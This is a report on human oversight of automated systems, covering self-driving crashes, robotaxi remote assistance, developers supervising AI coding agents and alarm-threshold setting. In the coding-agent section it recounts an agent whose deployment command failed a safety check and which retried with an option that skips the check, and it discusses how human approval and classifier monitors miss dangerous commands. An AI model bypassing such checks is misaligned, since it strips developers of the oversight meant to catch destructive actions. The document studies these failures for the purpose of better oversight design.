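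Jamieson and Skraaning also doubt that automation comes in a single amount that designers can turn up or down. Several airlines dropped policies based on fixed levels of automation because pilots combine autopilot functions in ways that can't be ranked from least to most automated. The widely used scale of driving automation from SAE, an engineering body, leaves out automatic emergency braking. Uber's test car in Tempe ranked far above an ordinary Volvo on that scale, but the ordinary Volvo would have done more by itself in an emergency. Herzberg would probably have survived if Uber had left the Volvo's automatic emergency braking on, even if the operator had been just as distracted.

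### The moral crumple zone

In 2019 an Arizona county attorney found no basis for criminal charges against Uber. In 2020 a grand jury indicted the operator for negligent homicide. She pleaded guilty in 2023 to the lesser charge of endangerment, and the judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation.

People in such jobs risk becoming what the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls "moral crumple zones". A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), Elish argues that the human operator of a complex system can similarly absorb the blame for its failures, protecting the system and its makers, even if the operator had little control over what happened. Her examples include the nuclear accident at Three Mile Island and the loss of Air France flight 447.

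The Tempe operator fits this description only in part. She had a clear view and working brakes, her training had covered people crossing in the middle of the road, and she was breaking a rule whose purpose was obvious. The NTSB, which does not assign legal blame, named her failure to monitor the car as the probable cause. It listed Uber's poor risk assessment, poor oversight of operators and lack of measures against complacency as contributing factors. But Uber had chosen a design that needed the operator's perfect attention at an unpredictable moment, and had removed the other safeguards that might have saved Herzberg when that attention failed. The criminal case dealt only with the operator's part, while all six of the NTSB's recommendations went to Uber, regulators and officials.

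In the seminar report by Langer and colleagues, Langer and Sarah Sterz support part of Elish's view by arguing that overseers are effective exactly when they are morally responsible for the outcome and have intentions that fit the role. If they are right, a company cannot fairly blame someone for failing to prevent harm if it put them in a job without the power or information to prevent it. Models of causal responsibility address a separate question: they try to quantify how much of the outcome a supervisor could have changed.

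### Cameras that watch the driver

Uber responded to driver inattention with a camera that checks where the driver is looking. Many cars now on sale have this kind of camera, but it has weaknesses. NTSB's *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026) covers two crashes in early 2024 that killed three people. Both involved Fords using BlueCruise, which steers and controls speed while the driver is supposed to watch the road. In each crash, the Ford hit a stationary car at more than 70 mph, and neither the driver nor the Ford braked.

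Ford's camera system timed how long the driver looked away, but a brief glance at the road reset the timer. The driver in San Antonio, Texas, kept looking at the car's screen, probably for navigation, and his short glances at the road were not enough for him to notice the stopped car. In Philadelphia, the driver had been drinking and was probably using her phone. The system could not distinguish a driver looking at the road from one looking at a phone held in front of it.

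A timer for single glances can miss much of a driver's distraction, as the Tempe crash shows. In just under three minutes before the crash, the operator looked down 23 times, but only seven glances lasted three seconds or more. The NTSB now wants Ford to add up short distractions over a longer period and to detect phones in the driver's line of sight. It has also asked the US road safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), to require driver monitoring that minimizes inattention and misuse.

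Better cameras can make a driver face the road, but a driver can look at a stopped car and still react late. The San Antonio car was travelling fast enough to cover 100 metres in three seconds. The NTSB therefore also recommends that Ford keep automatic emergency braking on whenever BlueCruise is driving. The version in these cars would probably not have recognised either hazard at that speed in the dark, but a newer federal standard covers such situations.

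### Remote assistance for robotaxis

Robotaxis, which carry passengers with nobody at the wheel, can't rely on a person to brake within three seconds. Waymo, which runs the largest US service, describes its approach in *Advice, not control* (2026). In February 2026 it had about 70 remote agents on duty for 3,000 cars, or one for every 43. The agents answer questions from the software rather than watch the cars. The software sends a question when it has low confidence about something, and it can use or reject the answer.

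This reverses the roles in the mammography studies, since the person now gives the advice and the machine decides. It also spares people the long, uneventful monitoring at which Mackworth's participants failed. But an agent can help only if the software detects that it needs help. The Tempe car's software kept changing its classification of Herzberg for four seconds without signalling any uncertainty to the operator, and it would not have alerted a remote agent either.

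Advice from a person can also make things worse. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) gives preliminary findings on an incident in Austin, Texas, in January 2026. A Waymo car correctly stopped for a school bus and sent a query to an agent in Michigan about whether it was a school bus with active signals. The agent answered no, and the car drove past while the bus's stop arms were still out. Five other vehicles passed the bus, and nobody was hurt.

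All seven companies that answered questions for *Remote Back Seat Operators*, from Senator Edward J. Markey's office, gave assurances that their cars would ignore dangerous advice. The Austin incident shows that this protection is limited, because the software requests help when its own evidence is poor, and it needs good evidence to reject a bad answer.

The software also makes such errors. Waymo recalled 3,067 vehicles in December 2025 to update how they behave around school buses. International Business Times' *Waymo's Driverless Cars Have a School Bus Problem* (2026) reports that NHTSA opened a new investigation in November 2026 because most of the incidents reported to it happened after Waymo said the update was complete.

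One support agent for 43 cars is enough only if the cars need help at different times. During a blackout in San Francisco in December 2025, so many cars requested help at once that Waymo's support agents could not keep up, and cars sat motionless at junctions, according to Thubron in *Tesla says its US-based robotaxi support is better than Waymo's Philippines team*. A stationary car is usually safer than a moving one that needs help, though a group of stationary cars can block a road. Anyone who supervises many software agents faces the same problem if too many need help at once.

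Tesla also lets remote staff drive its cars at up to 10 mph. Delay matters much more here than when staff advise a stationary car. Markey's office cites research suggesting that a lag of 0.3 seconds can make remote driving dangerous, but Tesla did not disclose its own lag. By October 2026 Tesla had reported five crashes under remote control, according to UA.News' *Five Tesla crashes recorded in the US during remote control*. The recorded speeds ranged from 0.4 to 9 mph, and the cars hit objects including a fence, a parked car and a dumpster. Engadget's *New crash data highlights the slow progress of Tesla's robotaxis* notes that a safety monitor was in the driver's seat in two of these crashes.

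Remote drivers take over when a car is already stuck in an awkward place, so five crashes do not show that they drive worse than the software. Comparing the two would require knowing how often remote drivers take over and in what situations, but all seven companies refused to tell Markey's office how often their remote staff intervene.

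## Supervision: developers overseeing AI coding agents

An AI coding agent is a program, built on a language model, that reads and edits a project's files and runs commands until it finishes a task or needs help. A developer who runs several agents faces a problem like that of Waymo's remote staff, because any of the agents may need help and one person can't watch them all. Much of the public data on how people supervise these agents comes from Anthropic, which makes Claude Code. Anthropic says Claude Code's users spend an average of 20 hours a week with it.

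A developer can check an agent's work before it acts, while it acts or after it finishes. With approval, the agent proposes a command, such as deleting a folder, and waits for permission. With monitoring, the agent acts without asking, but the developer can interrupt it. With review, the agent submits finished code as a pull request (a proposed change to a project's shared code), which a colleague reads before merging. In Baum and Laux's terms, the developer is a gate when approving commands and a switch when monitoring. Review is a gate only if the company forbids merging unreviewed code.

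Until August 2026, Claude Code asked developers for approval by default. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes the new default for most subscribers, in which an automatic classifier checks the agent's actions and blocks those that look destructive, irreversible or aimed outside the developer's own environment. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, the developer has to approve actions by hand again. The agent can therefore keep working while the developer is away, whereas before it would have stopped at its next request for approval.

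### How people use Claude Code

Many developers had stopped approving each action long before the default changed. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) measured this in "turns", which start when Claude begins working and end when it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted by the user.

| Measure | Newer users or earlier period | Experienced users or later period |
|---|---|---|
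| Sessions in which the user approves everything automatically | About 20% (under 50 sessions) | Over 40% (750 sessions) |
| Turns that the user interrupts | 5% (around 10 sessions) | About 9% |
| Length that one turn in a thousand exceeds | Under 25 minutes (autumn 2025) | Over 45 minutes (January 2026) |
| Interventions per session by Anthropic's own staff | 5.4 (August 2025) | 3.3 (December 2025) |

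Anthropic thinks that users start by approving actions one by one, so they rarely need to interrupt, and with experience switch to letting the agent run and stepping in when something goes wrong. That is plausible, but experienced users may also take on harder tasks that need more input. The figures also cover only accounts opened after 19 September 2025, so anyone who had reached 750 sessions by February 2026 had averaged about five a day. Such heavy users may have worked differently from the start.

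Users interrupt Claude for different reasons, so more interruptions don't necessarily mean closer supervision. In about 32% of interruptions, the user supplied missing technical context or a correction. In 17%, Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much, and in 7% the user already had enough help to continue alone.

The median turn lasted about 45 seconds. These figures predate the change of default and come from older models, so long unattended runs are probably more common now. Nuro, a self-driving vehicle company, lets research agents work overnight and reviews their pull requests in the morning. Vorwerck (2026), in *Running auto mode in production*, argues that approving every command becomes a bottleneck once sessions last for hours or run in parallel.

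Developers also found ways to avoid permission requests. By June 2026, about half of the active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written rules that allowed some commands to run without approval. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks switched off.

### What approval catches

Claude Code's users approve 97% of permission requests. This doesn't prove that they are careless, because a perfect reviewer would approve at least as many if fewer than 3% of the commands were harmful. Users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for whole tasks. They probably have more to say about a plan because they know what they want the program to do, while they may learn little from a single command.

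Anthropic tested how well human approval catches dangerous commands, using 1,053 paid testers. Partway through a coding session, one permission request showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. The testers knew they were in a study but not which behaviour it measured. Only 143 (13.6%) rejected the command. The rejection rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. Auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands.

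| | Auto mode blocked the command | Auto mode allowed it |
|---|---|---|
| Tester rejected it | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 |

By these counts, the testers would have added little to auto mode's check. Auto mode let 116 dangerous commands through, and the testers caught only six of them. They would have caught about 16 if their errors had been independent of auto mode's, so the commands auto mode missed were apparently harder for people to catch too. Asking a person to approve every command auto mode allowed would have raised the share of dangerous commands caught from 89.0% to 89.6%.

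The testers had less reason to be careful than developers working on their own projects, and Anthropic has an interest in the result because it sells the product. Anthropic also does not report how many harmless commands the testers or auto mode rejected in the experiment. This matters because a classifier that blocked every command would catch all the dangerous ones. Auto mode does not block everything, since at Gusto, one of the companies that use it, about 10% of sessions include at least one block.

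Data from real use supports the same conclusion, but less strongly. Among sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a seriously harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. But users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have worked on different things.

### Detecting an agent's errors

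Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, treat oversight as a signal detection task in which the signal is a machine error. Stopping a harmful command is then a hit, and stopping a harmless one is a false alarm. They distinguish a supervisor's sensitivity from their response bias, or threshold.

This distinction affects how the testers' poor results could be improved. A warning to be more suspicious might help if they could recognise dangerous commands but were reluctant to reject anything. If they could barely distinguish them from harmless ones, the warning would mostly make them reject more harmless commands. If the testers rejected harmless commands 3% of the time, as Claude Code's users do with requests in general, their d′ would be only about 0.8. This figure is rough because it combines two different groups of people, but it suggests that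 caution alone wouldn't solve the problem. The decline over a session could likewise come from lower sensitivity or a stricter threshold, as in Mackworth's experiments on vigilance.

Langer and colleagues apply the same model to unfair outputs, which is harder because someone must first choose a standard of fairness. A hiring system might select equal shares of men and women but reject qualified women more often than qualified men. A supervisor who objects has scored a hit if the standard compares how often qualified applicants are rejected, but has raised a false alarm if it compares the shares selected.

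According to *Keeping an Eye on AI*, a supervisor can detect an error only if the relevant information is available and they notice it and interpret it correctly. If an agent deletes a file but doesn't log the deletion, the developer has no record of it to notice. If the deletion is on line 400 of a 2,000-line log, the developer may miss it. A developer who sees it may still wrongly assume the file was temporary. When a model does more of its reasoning without writing it out, supervisors have less information to judge by.

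### When to step in

Once a supervisor has some evidence of a fault, they have to decide whether it is worth acting on. They should step in when

p × L > C,

where p is the probability of a fault given what the supervisor can see, L is the loss that stepping in would prevent if there is a fault, and C is the cost of stepping in. Dividing by L gives the threshold: intervene when p is greater than C/L.

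Suppose that interrupting an agent and checking its work takes five minutes.

| If the agent has made a mistake | Loss prevented | Step in when the chance of a fault is above |
|---|---|---|
| The developer can undo it in ten minutes | 10 minutes | 50% |
| The developer must spend two hours on repairs | 2 hours | 4.2% |
| The company loses a database that takes 1,000 hours to rebuild | 1,000 hours | 0.008% (1 in 12,000) |

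This is the formula for β* in another form, except that p already reflects the supervisor's evidence. A needless intervention wastes C, and failing to make a necessary one results in a net loss of L − C, because intervening would also have taken time.

The probability of a fault can change quickly as new evidence arrives. Anthropic gives the example of an agent whose deployment command failed a safety check, and which then retried with an option that skips the check. A developer who saw only the second command might let it pass, but one who had seen the failure should think a fault much more likely. The loss that a developer can prevent by stopping the agent also changes over time. Stopping an agent just before it deletes a database can prevent the whole loss, but a second later it may be too late to prevent any of it.

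L also has to allow for the chance that the person's correction is no better than the machine's planned action. In *Q-OIL* (2026), eight people experienced in remote operation supervised simulated robots and took over when they thought it necessary. Their action was better than the robot's in only 51.8% to 69.9% of corrections. They tended to step in when the robot's progress stalled, but a coding agent that moves quickly towards the wrong result may not show this sign.

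*MILE* (2025), a method for training robots from human corrections, uses a similar rule to predict what people will do. It assumes that the more someone prefers their own action to the one they expect from the robot, the more likely they are to intervene. They have to rely on this expectation because they must step in before the robot acts. Someone whose idea of the machine is out of date can therefore intervene too often after it has improved, or too rarely when they give it a task it can't do.

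### Too many interventions or too few

The testers in Anthropic's experiment intervened far too rarely, but other people rely too much on their own judgement. Douer and Meyer's weaker participants, for example, underused a much better system.

People may also intervene because they can't tell whether anything is wrong. *How a Visual Alert Reduced Unnecessary Human Intervention in an Automated Vehicle*, by Bogg and Birrell, studied people who monitored automated vehicles remotely. Their display showed how long a vehicle had been stationary and gave a visual alert after ten seconds. Operators made fewer unnecessary interventions with the alert. The alert probably helped them distinguish a stuck vehicle from one that had paused briefly.

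People can do more harm than good by intervening in the wrong cases. Oxford Law Blogs' *Putting a Human in the Loop* (2024) reports a study in which human monitoring of an algorithm made people more willing to use it but made its decisions less accurate.

These results are consistent if people miss rare errors among many routine requests, but interfere when they trust their own judgement too much or see a machine stop for no clear reason. This explanation is only a guess, because no experiment here compares these situations directly. The number of interventions is a poor measure of supervision. *Common Metrics to Benchmark Human-Machine Teams (HMT)* (2020) hypothesises that performance first rises and then falls as people intervene more. The rise in interruptions from 5% to 9% of turns in Claude Code could therefore be an improvement or a waste of time.

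### How many agents one person can supervise

Robotics researchers call the number of machines that one person can supervise the "fan-out". The simplest estimate is

fan-out = (unattended time / attention time) + 1.

Unattended time is how long an agent can work usefully by itself, and attention time is how long a developer then needs to check its work and give it more. If each agent works for 20 minutes and then needs 5 minutes of attention, a developer can attend to four others while one works, and so can supervise five in total.

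Five is the maximum because it assumes that each agent needs attention just as the developer finishes with the one before. In practice, two agents may finish together while the developer is still busy with a third. The next table uses a standard queueing model with the same averages of 20 and 5 minutes, but individual times vary randomly (many are short and a few are long).

| Agents | Average number working at any moment | Average wait for the developer each time |
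|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.8 | None |
| 3 | 2.2 | 2 minutes |
| 5 | 3.2 | 6 minutes |
| 8 | 3.9 | 16 minutes |

With perfect timing, a developer with five agents would have four working at any moment. Random timing reduces this to an average of 3.2. The developer can restart only one agent every five minutes, so adding more agents brings the average closer to four but never above it, and the extra agents spend most of their time waiting.

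Switching between tasks lowers the maximum fan-out further. If the developer needs three minutes to remember what an agent was doing, attention time rises to eight minutes and fan-out falls to 3.5. The typical Claude Code turn in early 2026 was too short for a developer to supervise many agents at once. An agent that stops after 45 seconds and then needs 45 seconds of attention allows a fan-out of only two. By the same formula, Waymo's ratio of 43 cars to each remote worker requires every car to run by itself for at least 42 times as long as it needs help.

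Fan-out also doesn't measure how well the person supervises. A developer who glances at each agent for ten seconds and approves everything could nominally supervise 121 agents that each work for 20 minutes. A company can get more output from each developer by using agents that need less checking or by having developers check less, and a count of agents doesn't distinguish between the two.

### Reviewing finished work

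*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a mid-sized software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a goal of doubling the number of pull requests merged per engineer within a year. The company reached that target in the tenth month, and by then it was labelling about 90% of its pull requests as written by AI.

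| | Before | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests per active developer per month | 21.2 | 44.3 |
| Share that at least one person reviewed | 89% | 68% |
| Share that an AI reviewed | About 19% | About 84% |
| Share on which a human reviewer wrote a comment | About 39% | About 21% |

AI probably didn't cause the whole increase in output. He and colleagues compared each developer's output before and after they started using AI with that of coworkers in the same months. Their main estimate is that AI use raised output by a factor of 1.46, though developers chose when to start and how much to use it.

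The number of pull requests grew 3.1-fold while the number of reviewers grew 1.5-fold, so there were about twice as many pull requests per reviewer. The typical reviewer still commented on about three a month, and most of the additional reviews were approvals without a comment, though reviewers may have read some of those pull requests carefully. The figures also imply that the number of pull requests that no person reviewed rose roughly ninefold.

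The fall in human review didn't obviously reduce code quality. The share of pull requests that undid an earlier change declined slightly, and developers were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. He and colleagues see this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but not against slower damage, such as code that is harder to maintain. With fewer people reading the code, some faults may also go unnoticed for longer.

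The company had unlimited budgets for AI tools and many new projects, so others may not see the same growth in output. The pressure on reviewers seems more widespread. In *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026), a survey of 239 reviewers, 77.8% reported having more pull requests to review since AI-written ones became common. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined merged pull requests from 224 organisations with AI projects. Among contributors it classes as "fleet operators", the share of pull requests that another person reviewed fell from about 50% in early 2024 to below 30%. AI-written pull requests also got less human review than others, but that gap disappeared when each contributor counted equally, so a small number of very productive people may account for much of it.

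Reviewers now use AI themselves. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) found that 79% of surveyed developers used it to understand pull requests or guide their review, and 25% used it to decide which changes within a pull request deserved attention. This saves time, but it makes the reviewer's judgement less independent. If an AI's summary leaves out a flaw, a reviewer who relies on the summary will probably miss it.

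### Making intervention quick and reversible

Several recent proposals try to make better use of the supervisor's limited attention. *A Decoupled Human-in-the-Loop System for Controlled Autonomy in Agentic Workflows* (Cheng and Cheng, 2026) proposes moving requests for human input out of individual agents and into one shared system. An organisation would define when an agent must ask, who should answer, what kind of answer is needed and which channel to use. Each request would show the proposed action, the state of the task and the agent's confidence. For example, an urgent question about a payment could go to a finance manager's phone, and a routine one to their email.

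Cheng and Cheng also suggest that an organisation might safely automate the kinds of action that people repeatedly approve. Anthropic's experiment is a reason for caution, because most testers also approved a dangerous command. Approvals are good evidence of safety only if the people giving them would have noticed a problem. An organisation could check this by inserting harmless test cases, as Anthropic did.

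Other proposals concern what the supervisor sees. *Joint Activity Design Heuristics for Enhancing Human-Machine Collaboration* (Jalaeian, Morey and Rayo, 2025) recommends making important signals look or sound distinct, emphasising changes from the normal state and showing data in context. A display for coding agents could follow this advice by highlighting an agent's first edit to a file outside its assigned folder, instead of listing every edit in the same way. Jalaeian and colleagues revised their recommendations after 21 practitioners tried them. The practitioners' feedback shows whether designers can use the advice, but not whether it helps supervisors catch more errors.

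Noticing a problem is of little use if the only remedy is to shut everything down. *Intervenability as a Design Requirement for Autonomy and Oversight within Human-Centered AI* (Herrmann, 2026) proposes "intervention interfaces" that let a person quickly start, finish and sometimes revise a temporary intervention, after which the machine resumes its work. For example, a driver whose car is parking itself could pause it until a group of small children has passed, steer for a moment, or make the car keep a greater distance from one particular tree. Because the intervention ends by itself and the interface shows that it has ended, nobody has to remember to switch the automation back on. This differs from parameter-setting, where the new limit stays in force for later cases.

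For a coding agent, a similar interface might let the developer pause one task, correct a single file and let the agent continue from there. This lowers C in the intervention rule, so developers can step in on weaker evidence. Making the agent's actions reversible lowers L, so developers need to step in less often. In Anthropic's February study, only 0.8% of the actions agents took through its public API appeared irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. If that estimate is roughly right, a system could ask for approval of every irreversible action and still send the supervisor fewer than one request per hundred actions.

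## Parameter-setting: users who set their own alarm thresholds

A developer moves from supervision to parameter-setting when they write a rule that lets a coding agent run certain commands without approval. A nurse also sets a parameter when choosing the heart rate at which a bedside monitor sounds, and so does an engineer when choosing the reading at which a tester rejects an item. Many devices leave this choice to their users, who know their own circumstances better than the manufacturer does, but that knowledge is often not enough to find a good setting.

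### What the user has to know

To set a threshold well, a user needs to know the base rate, how bad each kind of error is, the alarm's sensitivity (d′) and what people will do when it sounds.

Suppose 20% of a factory's items are faulty and missing a fault is as bad as scrapping a good item. Workers have only the tester's alarm to go on and scrap an item whenever the alarm sounds. The optimal criterion β* is then 0.8/0.2 = 4, so the alarm should sound only when the reading is at least four times as likely if the item is faulty as if it is good. The cutoff is (ln β*)/d′ standard deviations above the midpoint between the bell curves, which is 1.39 for a tester with a d′ of 1 and 0.69 for one with a d′ of 2.

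| Tester and cutoff, per 1,000 items | Faults caught (of 200) | False alarms | Total errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| No tester | 0 | 0 | 200 |
| d′ = 1, cutoff at the midpoint | 138 | 247 | 309 |
| d′ = 1, best cutoff (1.39) | 38 | 24 | 186 |
| d′ = 2, cutoff at the midpoint | 168 | 127 | 159 |
| d′ = 2, best cutoff (0.69) | 124 | 36 | 112 |

With the weaker tester, setting the threshold at the midpoint causes more errors than having no tester, even though the midpoint looks like a neutral choice. The best threshold for that tester catches fewer than one fault in five. Many users would think the alarm was broken and lower the threshold, which would cause more errors.

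Mistakes about the other facts also matter. If missing a fault were four times as bad as scrapping a good item, β* would be 1 and the midpoint would be the correct cutoff. A user of the weaker tester who wrongly believed only 10% of items were faulty would choose a cutoff of 2.20 and catch 9 faults instead of 38.

If workers ignored three alarms in ten at random, the tester would be less useful, but the best threshold would stay the same, because they would ignore the same share of true and false alarms. The best threshold changes if people respond less when a smaller share of alarms is true. *User Settings of Cue Thresholds for Binary Categorization Decisions* (Botzer, Meyer and colleagues, 2010) cites an experiment in which people responded less, and more slowly, under those conditions.

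With a low threshold, for example, the fraud filter flags 90 of 100 frauds, but only 8% of its alarms are true. With a higher threshold, it flags 65 of the frauds, and 31% of its alarms are true. If reviewers check half of the alarms at the low threshold and 90% at the higher one, they will catch 45 frauds at the low threshold and about 58 at the higher one, so the lower, more cautious setting catches less fraud.

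### An experiment with an adjustable tester

Botzer and colleagues tested how well people set a threshold when they know the base rate and the costs. In the first of two experiments, 72 industrial engineering students decided whether to produce or discard simulated items. They saw only a red or green light from a tester, not the items themselves. Each student set the tester's threshold by moving a line along a bar, and could change it after every ten items. After each decision, the screen showed whether it was right and how many points the student lost on it. The students could earn up to about $7.

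In each batch of 40 items, either 15% or 85% were faulty. The penalty was 120 points for a miss and 50 for a false alarm, or the other way round, and correct decisions carried no penalty. The screen displayed the base rate and penalties for each batch. One group of students received no further information. Another group also saw the tester's hit and false-alarm rates at any threshold they were considering. A third group saw the tester's predictive values, which are the chance that an item is faulty after a red light and the chance that it is good after a green one.

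The table gives the average settings, as values of ln β, of the two groups with extra information. A higher value means the tester needs stronger evidence before it shows red.

| Faulty items | Costlier error | Best setting | Group with predictive values | Group with hit and false-alarm rates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15% | Miss | 0.9 | 1.7 | 0.4 |
| 15% | False alarm | 2.6 | 1.9 | 1.2 |
| 85% | Miss | −2.6 | −1.9 | −0.8 |
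| 85% | False alarm | −0.9 | −1.7 | 0.0 |

Students who saw predictive values responded to the base rate almost perfectly. They moved their settings by about 3.6 between batches with few faults and batches with many, and the ideal was 3.5. But they hardly responded to costs, moving their settings by about 0.2 when the ideal was 1.7. Students who saw hit and false-alarm rates moved in the right direction for both, but not nearly far enough. Those without extra information also adjusted too little to the base rate. Other experiments have found the same under-adjustment, called "sluggish beta", in people's own judgements.

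Students given predictive values lost an average of 8.7 points per item, compared with 9.9 for those given hit and false-alarm rates and 11.8 for those given neither. Only the difference between 8.7 and 11.8 was statistically clear. The published figures imply that the tester had a d′ of about 2.5, so a student with perfect settings who always followed the light would have lost about 5 points per item. A student who also always followed it but used the predictive-value group's average settings would have lost about 5.5. Much of the actual loss must therefore have come from students whose settings were far from their group's average, and from decisions that went against the light. Students went against it 5–10% of the time, although it was the only evidence they had about an item.

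The second experiment, with 57 students, separated the effects of base rate and costs more cleanly. The best setting was 1.7 at first. Botzer and colleagues then changed either the base rate or the costs. Either change lowered the best setting to −0.9, so an ideal user would have reacted identically to both. Students given predictive values lowered their setting from 1.3 to −1.6 when the base rate changed, but only to 0.4 when the costs changed. Students given hit and false-alarm rates reacted about equally to both changes but moved only a third of the distance. Those given predictive values again lost the fewest points.

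This may be because many students, by their own account, looked for a threshold at which one of the two percentages on the screen was about 95% and the other about 85%. Predictive values depend on the base rate, so students who followed this rule had to change the threshold when the base rate changed. Neither kind of percentage depends on costs, so nothing on the screen prompted students to change the threshold when costs changed. Students found it hard to accept that a good threshold could have an unimpressive percentage.

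Botzer and colleagues point out that this habit would be much more harmful when faults are rare. If one item in 1,000 is faulty, a user of this tester who wants 80% of red lights to be true will catch only about 4% of the faults. They therefore recommend predictive values only where the base rate is not very low. Wherever possible, they prefer that the system calculate and set the threshold automatically.

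An earlier experiment by Lehto, Papastavrou and Giffen (1998), which Botzer and colleagues review, had more encouraging results. People who adjusted a warning threshold themselves moved it in the wrong direction about 30% of the time, but still did almost as well as people whose system always used the best threshold. Evidently, a poor setting may reduce performance only slightly if it isn't too far from the best one.

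### Learning the right setting from experience

The students in these experiments knew the base rate and the costs, and found out after every item whether they had been right. Most users of real alarms have to work these things out for themselves. In *The Intricacies of User Adjustments of Alerting Thresholds*, Meyer and Sheridan (2017) analyse when users can set a threshold correctly and when they cannot. They identify two obstacles: the right setting is hard to work out, especially because people react strongly to false alarms, and the information needed to choose it is hard to collect.

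The second obstacle is serious when events are rare. Suppose that one case in 1,000 is a true event and a user sees 100 cases a day. The user will need about 300 days to see 30 events, which are still too few to compare two settings. If one setting catches 90% of events and the other 80%, the first will catch about 27 of 30 and the second about 24, a difference that chance could easily produce or hide. Detecting the difference reliably would take about 200 events at each setting. That means 400,000 cases, or about 11 years, and the base rate or the alarm itself will probably have changed by then.

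The false-alarm rate is much easier to learn. The same user hears about 35 false alarms in the first week, and about 1,500 by the time 30 events have occurred. By then the alarm will have missed about three events, and the user may not know about any of them. If a miss is 1,000 times as bad as a false alarm, those three misses did twice as much harm as all the false alarms. But the user has had 1,500 experiences that favour raising the threshold and at most three that favour lowering it.

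More practice may not help much even when events are common. In *Two-detector signal detection analysis of learning to use alarms* (1997), people worked with a warning system through five blocks of 100 trials. They adapted quickly in the first block, but after that their responses moved only slowly towards the best strategy, and in some conditions not at all. The experiment concerned people's own decision thresholds rather than the alarm's, but someone who has not learned how to respond to an alarm after 500 trials is unlikely to learn how to set its threshold from a few dozen.

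### When staff cannot answer every alarm

The formula for β* treats each case separately and assumes that someone always has time to deal with it. *Deployment of AI-Assisted Interventions* (Chan, Han and colleagues, 2026) shows that the best threshold also depends on how many cases the staff can handle and how people respond to an alert. The paper models a service, such as a screening clinic, that uses an algorithm to flag people and encourages them to ask for an appointment. Some flagged people never ask, and some people ask without being flagged. If more people ask than the clinic can see, it chooses among them at random.

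In the main example, each of 100 people has a 10% chance of asking for an appointment, which rises to 60% if the algorithm flags them. Their chances of needing care are spread evenly from 0% to 100%, and the algorithm ranks them perfectly by that chance. The table extends the example to show how many of the people who need care would get an appointment on average.

| Share flagged | Requests | In need and seen, with 40 appointments | In need and seen, with 10 appointments |
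|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 20 | 14.0 | 7.0 |
| 30% | 25 | 17.8 | 7.1 |
| 40% | 30 | 21.0 | 7.0 |
| 60% | 40 | 26.0 | 6.5 |
| 100% | 60 | 20.0 | 5.0 |

With 40 appointments, the clinic should flag 60% of people, because a stricter threshold leaves appointments empty. With 10 appointments, it should flag 30%, because flagging more adds requests from people with less need, who take places from those with more. Chan and colleagues call this "cannibalization".

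Flagging too few people when there are 40 appointments does more harm than flagging too many when there are 10. With 40 appointments, a clinic that flags 40% of people instead of 60% sees five fewer people who need care. With 10 appointments, a clinic that flags 40% instead of 30% sees almost as many people who need care, though flagging everyone would waste two places. The right share to flag also depends on how often flagged people ask for an appointment. If they asked 90% of the time instead of 60%, flagging 37.5% of people would fill the 40 places.

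The same model applies to alarms that prompt staff to act, with a nurse's decision to respond replacing the patient's request. Chan and colleagues ran simulations based on data from an early-warning system for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, at eight hospitals in the NewYork-Presbyterian system. In these simulations, the benefit from commonly used thresholds was up to 40% lower than from the best threshold. When each predictor used its best threshold, one that was slightly less accurate overall could outperform a more accurate one by up to 22.8%, because only the part of the ROC curve near the chosen threshold matters.

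If Chan and colleagues are right, no manufacturer can choose the correct threshold in advance, because a setting that suits a fully staffed day shift may overwhelm two nurses at night. Someone on the ward can better judge how many alarms each shift can handle.

### Alarm limits in intensive care

Intensive care staff can adjust the alarm limits on bedside monitors for each patient. The monitors sound when heart rate, blood pressure or blood oxygen goes outside these limits. Balzer, Agha-Mir-Salim and Poncette (2023) cite reports that up to 99% of clinical alarms are false or need no action.

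Balzer and colleagues surveyed nurses and doctors from two surgical intensive care units at a large German academic hospital. Respondents agreed that a patient's reason for admission should influence the alarm limits for every vital sign in the survey. For patients with chronic lung disease, whose oxygen levels are often low, they typically wanted an urgent alarm at 88% oxygen saturation, compared with 90–92% for other patients. Only 73 of the 253 people invited completed the survey, so those with strong views about alarms may be overrepresented.

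Practice falls short of this. Balzer and colleagues report that staff at their own hospital adjust alarm limits ad hoc, with no standard procedure, and cite evidence that limits often stay at the manufacturer's values or carry over from the previous shift. *Understanding heart rate alarm adjustment in the intensive care units* found that staff had changed the heart-rate limits for only half of the patients. They usually made these changes in response to alarms that had already sounded, and the changes came too late and had little effect.

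*Alarm Management in Intensive Care* reports observations of a unit where staff also coped with alarms by pausing or ignoring most of them, except the most urgent, "red" ones. This change in compliance makes a low threshold less safe than it looks. But doctors and nurses also kept track of how a patient was doing by using alarms that needed no action. Alarms that nobody acts on can therefore be useful, so a count of them exaggerates the problem.

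Better limits can greatly reduce alarms. *Classification of Methods to Reduce Clinical Alarm Signals for Remote Patient Monitoring* (2023) reviews a project that cut weekly alarms by 89% with a package of changes that included heart-rate limits of 45 and 130 beats per minute. In another project, limits designed for particular heart procedures removed 80% of false alarms. *Improving the Quality of Nursing Care Through Clinical Alarm Management* reports that adjusting heart-rate and breathing limits by about 15% reduced alarms that needed no action by up to 43%, but it advises caution about the evidence as a whole.

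These figures are weak evidence that the new limits were better, because wider limits always produce fewer alarms. Judging the new limits also requires knowing how many emergencies staff noticed late or missed. Emergencies are rare compared with alarms, so a single ward, like a single user, will struggle to measure this.

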